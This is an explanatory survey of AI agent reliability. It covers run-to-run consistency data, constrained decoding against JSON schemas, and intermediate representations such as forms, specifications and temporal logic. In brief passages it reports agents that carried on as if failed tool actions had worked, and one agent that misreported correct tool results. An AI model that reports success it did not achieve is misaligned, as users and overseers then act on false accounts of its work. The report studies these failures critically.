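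Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that success rates alone cannot establish such a decline in the failure rate. Suppose half of all one-hour tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 30% chance, for an average of 60%. If the failure rate stays constant within each task, the chances for two-hour tasks are 81% and 9%, which average 45%. Squaring 60% would give only 36%, so the failure rate seems to have fallen when it hasn't, because easy tasks make up most of the successes.

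Repeated runs provide the missing information. In this example, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed is 45%, the same as the success rate for one run of a task twice as long. Similarly, four runs should all succeed about as often as one run of a task four times as long. Zhao cites an analysis of tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which the ratio was only 2.3 to 2.4. Another analysis of METR's data found that all runs of a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent.

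The agents' results were therefore more consistent across runs than a simple model predicts, which suggests that they could do some tasks almost every time and others almost never. The consistency may also mean that failures become more likely late in a task. Zhao concludes that telling these explanations apart would require testing the same task at several lengths.

### Repeated runs with newer models

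The tracker's newest models date from the spring of 2026, but other groups have tested later ones. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 507 business tasks, including changes to hotel bookings, 20 times each. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) tested agents on customer service and sales tasks in three runs. *E-Bench* (2026) also used three runs, on tasks that change data in software products. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 difficult programming tasks five times each.

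| Test | Model | Runs per task | Average success on one run | Tasks that succeeded on every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.6-sol | 20 | 61.9% | 22.0% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Li and colleagues | Kimi-K3 | 20 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3 | 85.5% | 78.2% |
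| *E-Bench* | Kimi-K3 | 3 | 73.8% | 58.8% |
| Vrdoljak and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 26.6% | 9% |
| Vrdoljak and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 23.4% | 15% |
| Vrdoljak and colleagues | Claude Fable 5.1 | 5 | 8.6% | 1% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 succeeded about equally often on a single run of the business tasks. But GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all 20 runs for 46.9% of the tasks, compared with 17.6% for Kimi-K3.

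On the programming tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 36, but GPT-6 Astra more often earned full marks on all five runs. A developer who can check several attempts and keep the best would do better with Opus 5.5, while one who needs the first attempt to be right might prefer GPT-6 Astra.

Here too, average scores stayed steady while results on individual tasks changed. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 480 of Banerjee and colleagues' 555 tasks in both the second and third rounds, but between those rounds 15 tasks went from pass to fail and 15 from fail to pass. Claude Fable 5.1 had the steadiest overall score of the seven models in Vrdoljak and colleagues' test, but its scores on individual tasks varied the most.

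Li and colleagues also found that, on average, about 80% of failures involved agents that did not recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search. Some agents carried on as if the action had worked. This is a further reason to doubt the Princeton study's near-perfect scores for coping with tool failures.

### Whether more capable agents will be consistent anyway

An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, so one could argue that improving accuracy is enough to make agents consistent. The tracker offers some support for this, since its four most accurate agents (74.6% to 80.0%) also have the four highest scores for outcome consistency. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites earlier research in which consistency on repeated tasks also tended to rise with accuracy.

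This link is partly arithmetic. An agent that succeeds on 80% of its runs must have an average outcome consistency of at least 0.36, because it fails too rarely to produce an even split on every task. At 50% accuracy, the minimum is close to zero. Outcome consistency is therefore less independent of capability than Rabanser and colleagues say.

They reply that the objection holds only near perfect accuracy, and that agents are far from it on realistic tasks. Researchers also keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Below that level, two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. The group also makes this point in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written for the American standards agency. Suppose two agents each succeed on 90% of runs. One always fails the same tenth of tasks, and the other has a 10% chance of failing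 any task on each run. The first completes 90% of tasks on all five runs, and the second about 59%. If the first agent's failures all involve the word "next", a developer can find the pattern and send those requests to a person, but the second agent's failures have no such pattern.

In the essay on the preprint, Rabanser and colleagues estimate that agents acting alone where mistakes are serious would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. They acknowledge that extending the current trend in a straight line would bring perfect reliability in about three years, but they reject that forecast because they expect each tenfold reduction in failures to be as hard as the one before. This expectation is a judgement, not a measurement, and they say that time will tell.

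The newer results support the group's argument that consistency can change separately from accuracy. GPT-6 Astra had a lower success rate on single runs than the older GPT-5.6-sol, but it completed more than twice as many of the business tasks on all 20 runs. However, this gain also shows that consistency can improve a great deal from one model to the next, so the slow progress in the Princeton data may not continue.

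### Automation and human review

An agent needs to be more consistent when nobody reviews its work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish tools that assist a person from systems that act on their own. A programmer who reviews each suggestion can reject the bad ones, which helps explain why coding assistants became popular while they were still unreliable. Without review, every failure reaches a customer or a database. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts on its own.

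Review helps only if the reviewer can see what might be wrong, which is another reason for a booking assistant to state the calendar date. Review also takes time, and people may check less carefully when an agent is usually right.

A single overall score is a poor basis for decisions about systems that act alone, because strength in one area can offset weakness in another. The agent with the lowest outcome consistency on the tracker still ranks seventh of 15 overall because its robustness score is 0.99. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes reporting each measure separately and setting a minimum for each before testing. A restaurant could require that at least 99% of its test bookings succeed on all five runs, and that rewording a request changes the date in at most 1% of cases. An assistant that missed either target would have to ask the customer to confirm every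 booking.

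## Outputs held to a schema while they are generated

An agent can fail to make a booking, even if it chose the right date, because its tool call lacks a required field or contains broken JSON. *Constrained decoding* prevents most of these failures by blocking, at each step of generation, every token that would break the schema.

OpenAI began offering this to developers on 6 August 2024 under the name Structured Outputs. Its earlier "JSON mode" made valid JSON more likely but did not guarantee the right fields. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (OpenAI, 2024) reports the company's own test on complex schemas. An older GPT-4 model followed the schema less than 40% of the time. A new version of GPT-4o trained on schemas followed it 93% of the time, and adding constrained decoding raised that to 100%. Those models are long out of date, but the figures show why OpenAI did not rely on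 training alone, which left about one output in 14 unusable.

Every provider and open-source serving engine now has its own version of constrained decoding, according to .txt's announcement *Your schema is a contract. We enforce it*. The company is behind Outlines, an early open-source library for the technique.

### From a schema to a list of allowed tokens

The software first converts the schema into a *grammar*, a set of rules that define which texts are valid. For `book_table`, one rule might define the arguments as a date, a time and a number of guests, all enclosed in braces. Another might define a date as four digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and two digits. OpenAI uses context-free grammars, whose rules can refer to themselves, so a schema can describe a web page made of boxes that contain other boxes to any depth. Some other engines use finite state machines, which are simpler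 but cannot generally express such nesting.

While the model writes, the software tracks the output's position in the grammar and updates the list of allowed tokens after every token. For example, an opening brace is allowed at the start, but after `{"da` another one would break the grammar, while `te"` would still be allowed.

The software then sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

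$$p'_i = \frac{p_i}{Z} \quad \text{for each allowed token } i, \qquad Z = \sum_{j \text{ allowed}} p_j.$$

Suppose the model has reached the date field and has three possible continuations, each treated as a single token. The temperature is 1.

| Continuation | Logit | Probability before masking | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026-12-11 | 2.0 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| 2026-12-18 | 1.9 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
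| next Friday | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0 |

The allowed tokens have a total probability of 0.84, so the software divides each token's probability by 0.84. Restricting the output to these tokens removes the text that the booking software could not read. But the margin between the two dates is still 0.1, and two sampled runs still produce different dates about half the time. A typo or a rounding difference can still change the result of greedy decoding.

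### What the guarantee covers

The finished call will parse and have the required fields with the right types. It may still contain the wrong date, since 11 and 18 December both fit the schema. A rule that specifies only the number of digits would even allow 2026-12-45, so the booking software has to check the value.

OpenAI listed several exceptions at launch. The model can refuse a request for safety reasons, and the response then carries a separate refusal message that the application can detect. The output can also reach its length limit before the JSON is complete. If it stops at `"date": "2026-12-1`, a program that repairs the JSON by adding the missing quotation mark and brace may book 1 December. Several tool calls made at once might not match their schemas. OpenAI also supported only part of JSON Schema, the standard language for writing schemas.

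The first request with a new schema was slower, usually by less than 10 seconds but sometimes by up to a minute, because the software had to build the grammar. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, quoted by Willison, says failures are also rarer but more serious, because when a model goes wrong it can get stuck in a loop of technically valid output.

Masking can also turn an error the software would have caught into one it accepts. Suppose a customer asks for a table on the garden terrace, which the restaurant's software calls "patio", and the schema allows only "patio" and "garden room". Without a constraint, the model writes "patio" on 50% of runs, "garden terrace" on 45% and "garden room" on 5%. The software rejects "garden terrace", and the application can try again. With the constraint, the model can still start with "garden", because "garden room" is valid. It does so on half of its runs and must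 then write "room". The share of calls with a valid but wrong area rises from 5% to 50%.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) calls token masking myopic for this reason. If the application instead discarded every invalid output and tried again, "patio" would make up 91% of the accepted calls. Sampling from that distribution is usually impractical, so researchers have developed approximations. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) credits Reddy and colleagues with showing that the distortion depends on how much probability the allowed tokens had before masking. In the terrace example, "room" had only a 10% probability after "garden", so the distortion is large.

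### Closed lists of values

A schema can also list the values a field may take. In one of OpenAI's launch examples, a user asks for orders from May of last year that were fulfilled but not delivered on time. The schema lists seven columns the query may return and six comparison operators it may use. But it accepts any text as the name of a column to filter by, and any text or number as the value to compare, so the model could still filter by a column that doesn't exist or by the wrong year.

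In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) measured how such restrictions affect accuracy. In one task, models had to join the last letters of four names. A format constraint allowed any text as the answer, while a validity constraint allowed only four letters. Adding the validity constraint improved accuracy by up to 17.4%, and did so more consistently than the format constraint.

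This works only if the right answer is on the list. Suppose the restaurant's software lists only dates with free tables, and 11 December is full. The model then cannot choose the 11th, and it may book the 18th on every run, even for customers who meant the 11th.

The values also have to be easy to tell apart. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, Murin (2026) had GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano extract information from 1,500 hospital discharge summaries. Three prompts expressed the same schema in different words, and the schema included 17 fields with the values "yes", "no" and "not documented". On a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, agreement between prompts was typically 0.68 for GPT-5.4 and 0.69 for the smaller model.

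When Murin merged "no" with "not documented", the scores rose to 0.91 and 0.81. In a larger sample run with the smaller model, 69% of disagreements were about whether a note ruled something out or didn't mention it, and only 2% were between "yes" and "no". A developer who doesn't need to separate "no" from "not documented" can therefore get steadier output by merging them.

The schema also had 47 categories for the main reason for admission. Changing the prompt changed GPT-5.4's choice for about one patient in eight, and disagreement was especially common for catch-all categories such as "other". These figures may overstate the agreement between independently written prompts, because Murin had used an automatic procedure to revise one prompt where its results differed from those of the other two.

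### How well the engines enforce schemas

*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested six constrained-decoding systems on schemas from real software, drawn from a collection of nearly 10,000. The table shows the share of schemas for which each system produced valid output. The easy GitHub schemas have 10 to 30 fields, and the hard ones 100 to 500.

| System | Function calls | GitHub, easy | GitHub, medium | GitHub, hard |
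|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 90% | 65% | 38% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 86% | 69% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 95% | 75% | 57% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 79% | 52% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 59% | 29% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Gemini | 86% | 7% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The open-source engines all ran the same small Llama model, while OpenAI and Google used their own models, so the two groups are not directly comparable. OpenAI's figures are low mostly because it rejected many schemas. It accepted only 9% of the hard schemas, but its output was valid for all of them. Outlines often failed because it exceeded the test's 40-second limits.

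An engine that accepts a schema without fully enforcing it is riskier, because the developer gets no warning. On a separate official test suite with 45 categories of schema features, XGrammar allowed some invalid output in 38 categories and Guidance in one. Any of these systems should handle a booking form with three simple fields, but a developer who relies on a less common feature should check that the engine enforces it.

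Constrained decoding can also be faster than ordinary generation. With function-call schemas, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 15.4 milliseconds per token without constraints and 6.4 with Guidance. Guidance saves time by skipping ahead where the grammar allows only one continuation, such as a required field name. Llama.cpp and Outlines took about 30 milliseconds per token, and Outlines also needed 3.5 seconds to prepare each schema.

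On three reasoning tasks, accuracy was 0 to 3.7 points higher with constraints than without. Guidance did best on all three. Geng and colleagues released the benchmark through the Guidance project, so an independent ranking would be more convincing. The results date from January 2025, and the engines have probably changed since.

### Whether a required format harms reasoning

Those gains contradict an earlier, well-known paper. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that models often reasoned worse when they had to answer in JSON, XML or YAML instead of ordinary prose. JSON mode was usually the worst for reasoning, though it often helped with classification. One cause of the worse reasoning was the order of the fields. When GPT-3.5 joined the last letters of names in JSON mode, it always wrote the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not improve the answer.

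Formatting errors probably caused some of the loss. Claude 3 Haiku solved 87.0% of school mathematics problems when asked for JSON, but only 23.4% when the prompt also specified a schema. Tam and colleagues report a 60% parsing error rate for this model and task in JSON, which could account for nearly all of the drop, although they say that parsing errors were not the main reason for the gaps they found. Constrained decoding would have prevented most of these parsing errors.

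In *Say What You Mean*, a reply from the developers of Outlines, Kurt points out that the structured and unstructured tests used different prompts. One JSON-mode prompt told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or describing the fields. Kurt also questions the use of a second model to extract answers from prose. On one set of recorded answers, measured accuracy was 35% with a strict text pattern, 57% with the second model and 61% with a more flexible set of patterns.

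Kurt then reran three tasks with Llama-3-8B and better prompts, and accuracy was 1 to 4 points higher with constraints than without. The largest gain, 4 points, was about six answers on a 150-question test, and .txt has a commercial interest in the outcome. The results are better evidence that constraints did no great harm than that they helped.

Lee and colleagues measured the effects of asking for a format and enforcing it separately. In six open-weight models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. One likely reason is that models write less when they have to use a format. In 71% of comparisons, the structured answer was shorter than the free-form one, and answers were most likely to become wrong where the length changed most.

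Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format, and enforcing JSON did not reduce their accuracy overall. But enforcing XML cut GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on mathematics by 59 points, because it filled the answer field with placeholder text instead of solving the problem.

In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) found a much larger effect in one of the same models. On 100 hard mathematics problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7% in free text and 52.5% in JSON. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% both ways. The set-up probably explains the difference from Lee and colleagues' result. Fan's prompt asked for a long JSON document with several fields of analysis, and Haiku often reached the length limit before finishing. A longer limit did not help GPT-4o-mini, which still lost 28 points.

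Fan suggests that formatting competes with reasoning when a model has little spare capacity. This is plausible but hard to test, because Haiku and Sonnet were almost equally accurate in free text. A developer could not have told from those scores which model would fail. Fan also cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports the most worrying result for tool calls. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model small enough to run on a personal device, turned 200 requests into calendar entries. Every entry fitted the schema, both when only the prompt asked for JSON and when decoding was constrained. But 91.5% of the entries were correct with the prompt alone, compared with 48.0% with constrained decoding, where nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

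Masking should change very little when the model already writes valid entries, so something else must have differed between the two tests. The prompt or the sampling may have changed, or the engine may have enforced a field order or spacing style that the validity check ignored. The drop is therefore weak evidence against masking itself, but it is a good reason to test the values after switching constrained decoding on.

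Nguyen and colleagues make the theoretical case for constraints. Let $Y^*$ be the correct answer, let $P$ and $P_C$ be probabilities without and with the constraint, and let $Z_t$ be the total probability of the allowed tokens at step $t$ of writing $Y^*$. If $Y^*$ fits the schema, then

$$P_C(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T} \geq P(Y^*),$$

because no $Z_t$ is greater than 1. A constraint can therefore never make the correct answer less likely, provided that the prompt and any earlier reasoning stay the same. In their experiments, which met those conditions, constraints raised the accuracy of six Qwen models on the last-letter task by 2.8 to 5.8 points.

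The proof is compatible with the terrace example, where the probability of "patio" stayed at 50% while the wrong but valid answer became ten times as likely. The proof also counts every answer outside the schema as wrong. Geng and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that would write "89,000" where the schema allows only digits. A person would accept "89,000", but with the comma blocked, the model might put a zero in its place and write "890000".

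Together, the tests suggest that masking alone does little harm. The larger risk comes from prompts that make a model put its reasoning into a fixed format or leave it out. That risk is probably small for a short booking request sent to a recent hosted model.

### Reasoning first and filling in the schema afterwards

A common compromise is to let the model reason freely and apply the schema only to the result. The simplest version puts a reasoning field before the answer field, as OpenAI does in one of its examples, so that the model writes its reasoning first, though still inside JSON.

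In another version, the model answers in ordinary prose and a second call converts the answer to the required format. In Lee and colleagues' tests of open-weight models, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and significantly reduced it in two. Letting the model reason in a hidden scratchpad before writing the structured answer improved accuracy in 43 combinations but reduced it in 11. In Fan's test, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 54% to 82% when it reasoned first, compared with 89% in free text.

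Two calls take longer and use roughly twice as many tokens. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a method that needs only one call. The model writes freely until it produces a particular token, such as the one that marks the end of its text, and then the software turns on the constraint. The method added fewer than 15 tokens.

With all of these methods, as with any reasoning model, the model may settle the date before the schema takes effect.

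### Whether a schema makes the values agree

Few studies measure whether a schema makes field values agree more often across repeated runs or paraphrases. The closest evidence is about average accuracy, which can stay the same even when individual answers change. Nguyen and colleagues ran the last-letter task with nine prompts, with and without constraints on the final answer. Constraints made the answers more accurate but hardly less sensitive to the prompt. For the six Qwen models, the standard deviation across prompts changed by at most 0.8 points, and it rose for two of them.

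Tam and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's answers in ordinary prose with its answers under OpenAI's Structured Outputs. With Structured Outputs, the standard deviation across prompts fell from 3.95 to 0.68 points in school mathematics, but rose from 5.67 to 6.86 on an object-tracking task and barely changed on the last-letter task. The prompts also differed between the two conditions, so the schema may not be the cause.

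Suitable measures already exist. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) scores JSON validity separately from the accuracy of the values. *CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing* (2025) defines a stability score for repeated requests, which is higher when one output dominates and zero when the two most common outputs tie. Murin measured agreement between prompts directly, but always with a schema, so the study cannot show how the schema affected agreement.

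A fair comparison would also have to separate agreement from validity. With the probabilities in the date example, two runs give the same usable date about 35% of the time without the constraint and 50% with it. This improvement comes entirely from blocking "next Friday". The constraint doesn't make the choice between the 11th and the 18th more consistent, since pairs of unconstrained runs that both give a usable date also agree 50% of the time.

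## A code-analysis chatbot built in three ways

A schema fixes the form of a model's output, but the developer still chooses what the output describes. The output can describe a finished action, such as a booking with a calendar date, or it can be an *intermediate representation*, a small typed description of what the user wants that ordinary code turns into the action. With an intermediate representation, the restaurant's model could copy "next" and "Friday" into two fields, and a calendar function would work out the date.

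In *Less Is More*, Narasimhan (2026) tested whether this extra step makes answers more accurate, using three versions of a chatbot that answers questions about source code. In the first, the model writes a query itself. In the second, it fills in a small form, and in the third, it calls tools in a loop.

### The three designs

The chatbot relies on Joern, a program that analyses source code without running it. Joern turns the code into a *code property graph*. *Bridging Code Property Graphs and Language Models for Program Analysis* (2026) explains that this graph combines the code's syntax, the paths its execution can take, and the ways its data and conditions depend on one another. An analyst can use it to check, for example, whether text typed by a website visitor can reach a database command. The check has to be written as a query in CPGQL, a specialised language that is rare in models'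 training data.

With direct writing, the model receives the question, a guide to CPGQL and some worked examples, and writes the query. With the form, the model fills in a JSON object without being shown CPGQL, and an ordinary program called the mapper builds the query. The form offers five query types, ten output columns and three kinds of data-flow endpoint. The agent can call five tools, such as one that finds functions and one that traces data, for up to ten steps before it writes an answer. All three designs give the model up to three attempts when it makes an error it can correct.

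### One request through the mapper

Suppose a user types "trace how user input reaches the database query in processOrder". In Narasimhan's example, the model returns a JSON object with four fields:

| Field in the JSON | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `"query_type": "data_flow"` | Trace data through the code |
| `"source": {"kind": "parameter", "method": "processOrder"}` | The data starts in the parameters of this function |
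| `"sink": {"kind": "call", "name": "execute"}` | The data may end up in a call with this name |
| `"output_columns": ["code", "lineNumber"]` | Report the code and its line number at each step |

The model has interpreted "user input" as the parameters of the function `processOrder`. It has also inferred that "database query" probably means a call to `execute`, because Java programs often run database commands with a function of that name. The request doesn't mention `execute`, so the form still depends on the model's knowledge of Java.

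The mapper checks that the form fits the schema, picks the template for data-flow queries and inserts the names. Following the pattern in Joern's *Data-Flow Steps*, the query would look roughly like this:

```
def source = cpg.method.name("processOrder").parameter
def sink = cpg.call.name("execute").argument
sink.reachableByFlows(source)
```

Here `cpg` is the graph. The query collects the parameters of `processOrder` and the values passed to any call named `execute`, then finds the paths from the first to the second. Joern also has a `reachableBy` command, which returns only the starting points. A model that writes its own queries can confuse it with the command used here on any request, whereas the developer of the mapper has to choose correctly only once.

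The mapper also removes some variation between runs. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model produces form $x$, and let $f(x)$ be the query that the mapper builds from it. The probability of query $q$ is

$$P(q) = \sum_{x:\,f(x)=q} p(x),$$

and two independent runs produce the same query with probability

$$\sum_q P(q)^2 \;\geq\; \sum_x p(x)^2.$$

The right-hand side is the probability that two runs produce the same form. The queries agree at least as often as the forms do, because the mapper turns identical forms into identical queries and may also turn different forms into the same query. For example, if a model lists two filters in either order with equal probability, the forms match half the time, but the queries always match because the mapper puts the filters in a standard order. The mapper does not correct differences in which sink the model fills in.

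### Results

Narasimhan wrote 20 questions about two Java projects, one a library of common utilities and the other a deliberately insecure web application. Seven questions are about the structure of the code, seven are about how data moves through it, and six are about both. Four open-weight models answered each question three times at temperature zero. An answer counted as correct if it matched the output of a query Narasimhan had written by hand.

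| Model | Direct writing | Form | Agent | Forms that produced a working query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43.3% | 58.3% | 25.0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.0% | 55.0% | Excluded | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.7% | 35.0% | 15.0% | 65.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0% | 35.0% | 15.0% | 53.3% |

The form gave the best results with every model. With Qwen 72B, nearly all of the gain came from questions that trace data, where the form was right in 15 of 21 attempts and direct writing in 7. The form was ahead by one attempt on questions about structure, and the two tied on combined questions. The large gain on data-tracing questions makes sense because the form has separate fields for the source and the sink, and data-flow queries are the hardest kind to write from scratch.

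The small models gained only 3 to 5 points because they often broke the schema. When their forms produced a working query, the result was right 54% of the time for Qwen 7B and 66% for Llama 8B, about as often as for the large models. Narasimhan suggests enforcing the schema during generation. That would probably raise the small models' scores, but perhaps not to 54% and 66%, since they may have broken the schema mostly on the harder questions.

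The form also made the small models' errors easier to notice. When Llama 8B wrote queries directly, all of them ran, but 70% returned a wrong result. With the form, 18% of its attempts returned a wrong result and 47% failed with an error. An error message is annoying, but a user may act on a wrong list of security flaws.

The agent performed worst and used the most resources. With Qwen 72B, it used eight times as many tokens as the form on average and took 32 seconds per question, compared with less than 5 for the form. In 8 of 60 attempts, it reached the ten-step limit without an answer. In others, it received the right result from a tool but misreported it. The form solved every question that the agent solved.

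Narasimhan attributes this to errors that add up over several steps, and notes that 90% accuracy per step would give about 59% over the agent's average of 4.8 steps. But the agent scored 25%, which would correspond to only about 75% accuracy per step. Grading explains part of the gap, because the agent answers in text, which is harder to compare with the correct output. A more lenient comparison raised its score to 35%, still below direct writing. Narasimhan excluded the agent's results for Llama 70B because 36 of its 60 attempts failed on the hosting service, due to either usage limits or tool calls that the software could not read.

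### How far the results reach

A difference of 15 points is three questions out of 20, and a difference of 25 points is five. The three repetitions add little evidence, because a model at temperature zero usually gives the same answer each time. Narasimhan, the sole author, also wrote the questions, the correct answers, the form and the mapper.

The mapper covers every question in the benchmark, so the form could express every request. Real users would make requests it could not express, and direct writing and the agent might do better on those. Even with full coverage, Qwen 72B did not always fill in the form correctly, and it failed to solve seven of the 20 questions with any of the designs. (The count is six in the paper's text but seven in its results for each question.)

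All four models date from 2024, and newer agents use tools much better. In *APG*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 38 narrowly defined operations for analysing programs and tested them on 812 defects in C and C++ code. The agents repaired more defects than the alternatives tested. Letting the agent choose operations, rather than putting the analysis into the prompt in advance, raised first-attempt success by about 18 points and cut the input by 90.8%. The test did not include a form, so it does not reverse Narasimhan's ranking, but it is a good reason not to apply that ranking to current agents. Each of the 38 operations also limits what the model can write, much as the form does.

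Other systems limit the model further. Narasimhan describes IRIS, in which the model only labels functions as sources or sinks of untrusted data, and ordinary code does the rest. IRIS found 55 vulnerabilities with GPT-4 in a test where CodeQL, a standard analysis tool, found 27 on its own.

Narasimhan measured accuracy with one wording per question, so the experiment can't show prompt sensitivity, and its repeated runs give only a hint of non-determinism. With the form, Qwen 72B solved 11 questions on all three runs and two on only one run. With direct writing, it solved one of those two on every run but had mixed results on at least three questions.

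*SQLStructEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured stability more directly. Seven models wrote ten database queries for each of 1,034 questions, and the study compared the structure of the queries. Models often wrote several different queries that all returned the right answer. To count singers, for example, a model may write `COUNT(*)` on one run and `COUNT(Singer_ID)` on the next. The second query skips any row without an ID, so the two give the same answer only while every singer has one.

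When the models filled in a JSON description and a program compiled it into a query, accuracy improved, as did agreement among the correct queries generated from repeated runs of the same wording. In separate tests, *SQLStructEval* found that paraphrasing the question could change the structure of a query.

### What-if questions and interactive screens

Narasimhan's form describes a query. In *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications*, Gathani, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use the same approach to describe a whole screen of sliders and charts. Their system answers what-if questions, such as how many customers would leave if complaints fell by half. They collected 405 questions about five datasets and recorded the intended analysis for each one.

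Three models first wrote the code for the screen in one pass, without any intermediate representation, for 150 questions each. GPT-5 produced no working screen for 20.7% of the questions, GPT-4o for 44.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 17.3%. Depending on the model, 35.5% to 81.9% of the working screens misrepresented some part of the question, most often the goal of the analysis or its constraints.

These errors are hard to see. One question was how much two kinds of advertising would have to increase for sales to pass $950,000 in weeks when a third kind was low. GPT-5's screen had sliders, a chart and a clear answer that sales could reach at most $933,027. But the code had trained its prediction model on all weeks instead of only those when the third kind was low, and had tried only a coarse grid of increases. Gathani and colleagues' own system found increases that brought predicted sales to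 $1,253,612. A manager who saw only GPT-5's screen would have given up on a target that the data suggest is within reach.

In their system, the model writes a *declarative specification*, a JSON object that states what the analysis should do but not how to do it. It has named fields for the outcome, the goal, the subset of data, the changes to try and the limits. A compiler turns the specification into a screen, and the same specification always gives the same screen.

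GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a specification for all 405 questions, and 52.4% of the 1,215 specifications were correct. Of the incorrect ones, 58 failed to compile and 520 compiled into plausible screens that answered the wrong question. Those 520 were 45% of the specifications that compiled, within the range for directly written code. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different sets of questions and partly different models, but it suggests that the specification prevented broken screens much more than it prevented misreadings. Gathani and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and argue that the specification's main benefit is that people can find the errors.

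In one of their examples, the question was what would happen if a score rose by 0.5, but the specification set the score to 0.5. In another, the question was which predictors were strongest, but the field for how many to show contained −5 instead of 5, so the screen listed the weakest ones. Someone who knows the format can spot either mistake by reading one field, whereas in directly written code they might have to read the whole program.

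Models were poor at finding the errors themselves. They were right 64% of the time when asked whether a specification contained any error, and they flagged far more specifications than people did. Gathani and colleagues therefore had a person name the type of error, then gave the model an explanation of it, two or three worked corrections and an instruction to fix the specification. This reduced the number of incorrect specifications from 578 to 238 and raised the share of correct ones to 80.4%. Some repairs introduced new errors because the model rewrote the whole specification and sometimes changed a field that had been right. Letting it edit only the faulty field might prevent this.

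The 80.4% does not prove that specifications are easier to repair than code, because the researchers did not try a similar repair on the code. The models also had help before the repair stage, when people corrected the type of analysis if a model chose the wrong one and the researchers extended the format if it could not express a question. The people who named the errors knew the format and what each question was supposed to mean. Gathani and colleagues have not yet tested whether ordinary users can read a specification and notice that it is wrong.

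Some of the errors may also be reasonable readings of the questions. The two people who recorded the intended analyses initially disagreed on 44% of the questions, though they resolved nearly all of these disagreements by discussion. A specification can make an ambiguity visible, but like the restaurant's date field, it can hold only one reading.

### Translating reworded sentences into logic

Research on temporal logic provides more evidence about rewording. Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about time, which engineers use to check designs or to generate controllers for machines. It has operators such as G ("at every moment from now on") and F ("now or at some later moment"). "Every message is eventually delivered" becomes

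$$G(\text{message} \rightarrow F\,\text{delivered}),$$

which means that whenever there is a message, delivery follows at some point. A formula like this is an intermediate representation too, because the model writes it and other software acts on it. Software can also check whether two formulas mean the same thing, so a test does not have to penalise a model for writing a correct formula in an unexpected way.

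For *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) generated 1,475 formulas and expressed each one in English in four ways. A program with fixed rules wrote a stiff, literal version, and three models paraphrased it. Five other models then translated all the sentences back into logic. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 67.7% correct without examples and 69.0% with them. GPT-5.5 scored 62.8% and 66.8%.

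Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex, while the length of the English sentence made less difference. Many of the formulas are far more complex than a restaurant booking, so the scores are a poor guide to how well the models handle simple requests. Bayat and colleagues do not report how often a model got all four versions of a formula right, so these averages do not show how consistent the models were across wordings.

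Some of the test sentences needed correction. The researchers checked every paraphrase that no model had translated correctly and rewrote 29.3% of all the paraphrases, which raised the models' average scores by 9 to 11 points. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) reports a similar problem in tests of robots that follow instructions. One author judged that 78 of 240 paraphrases (32%) changed the task, although a model had approved them all.

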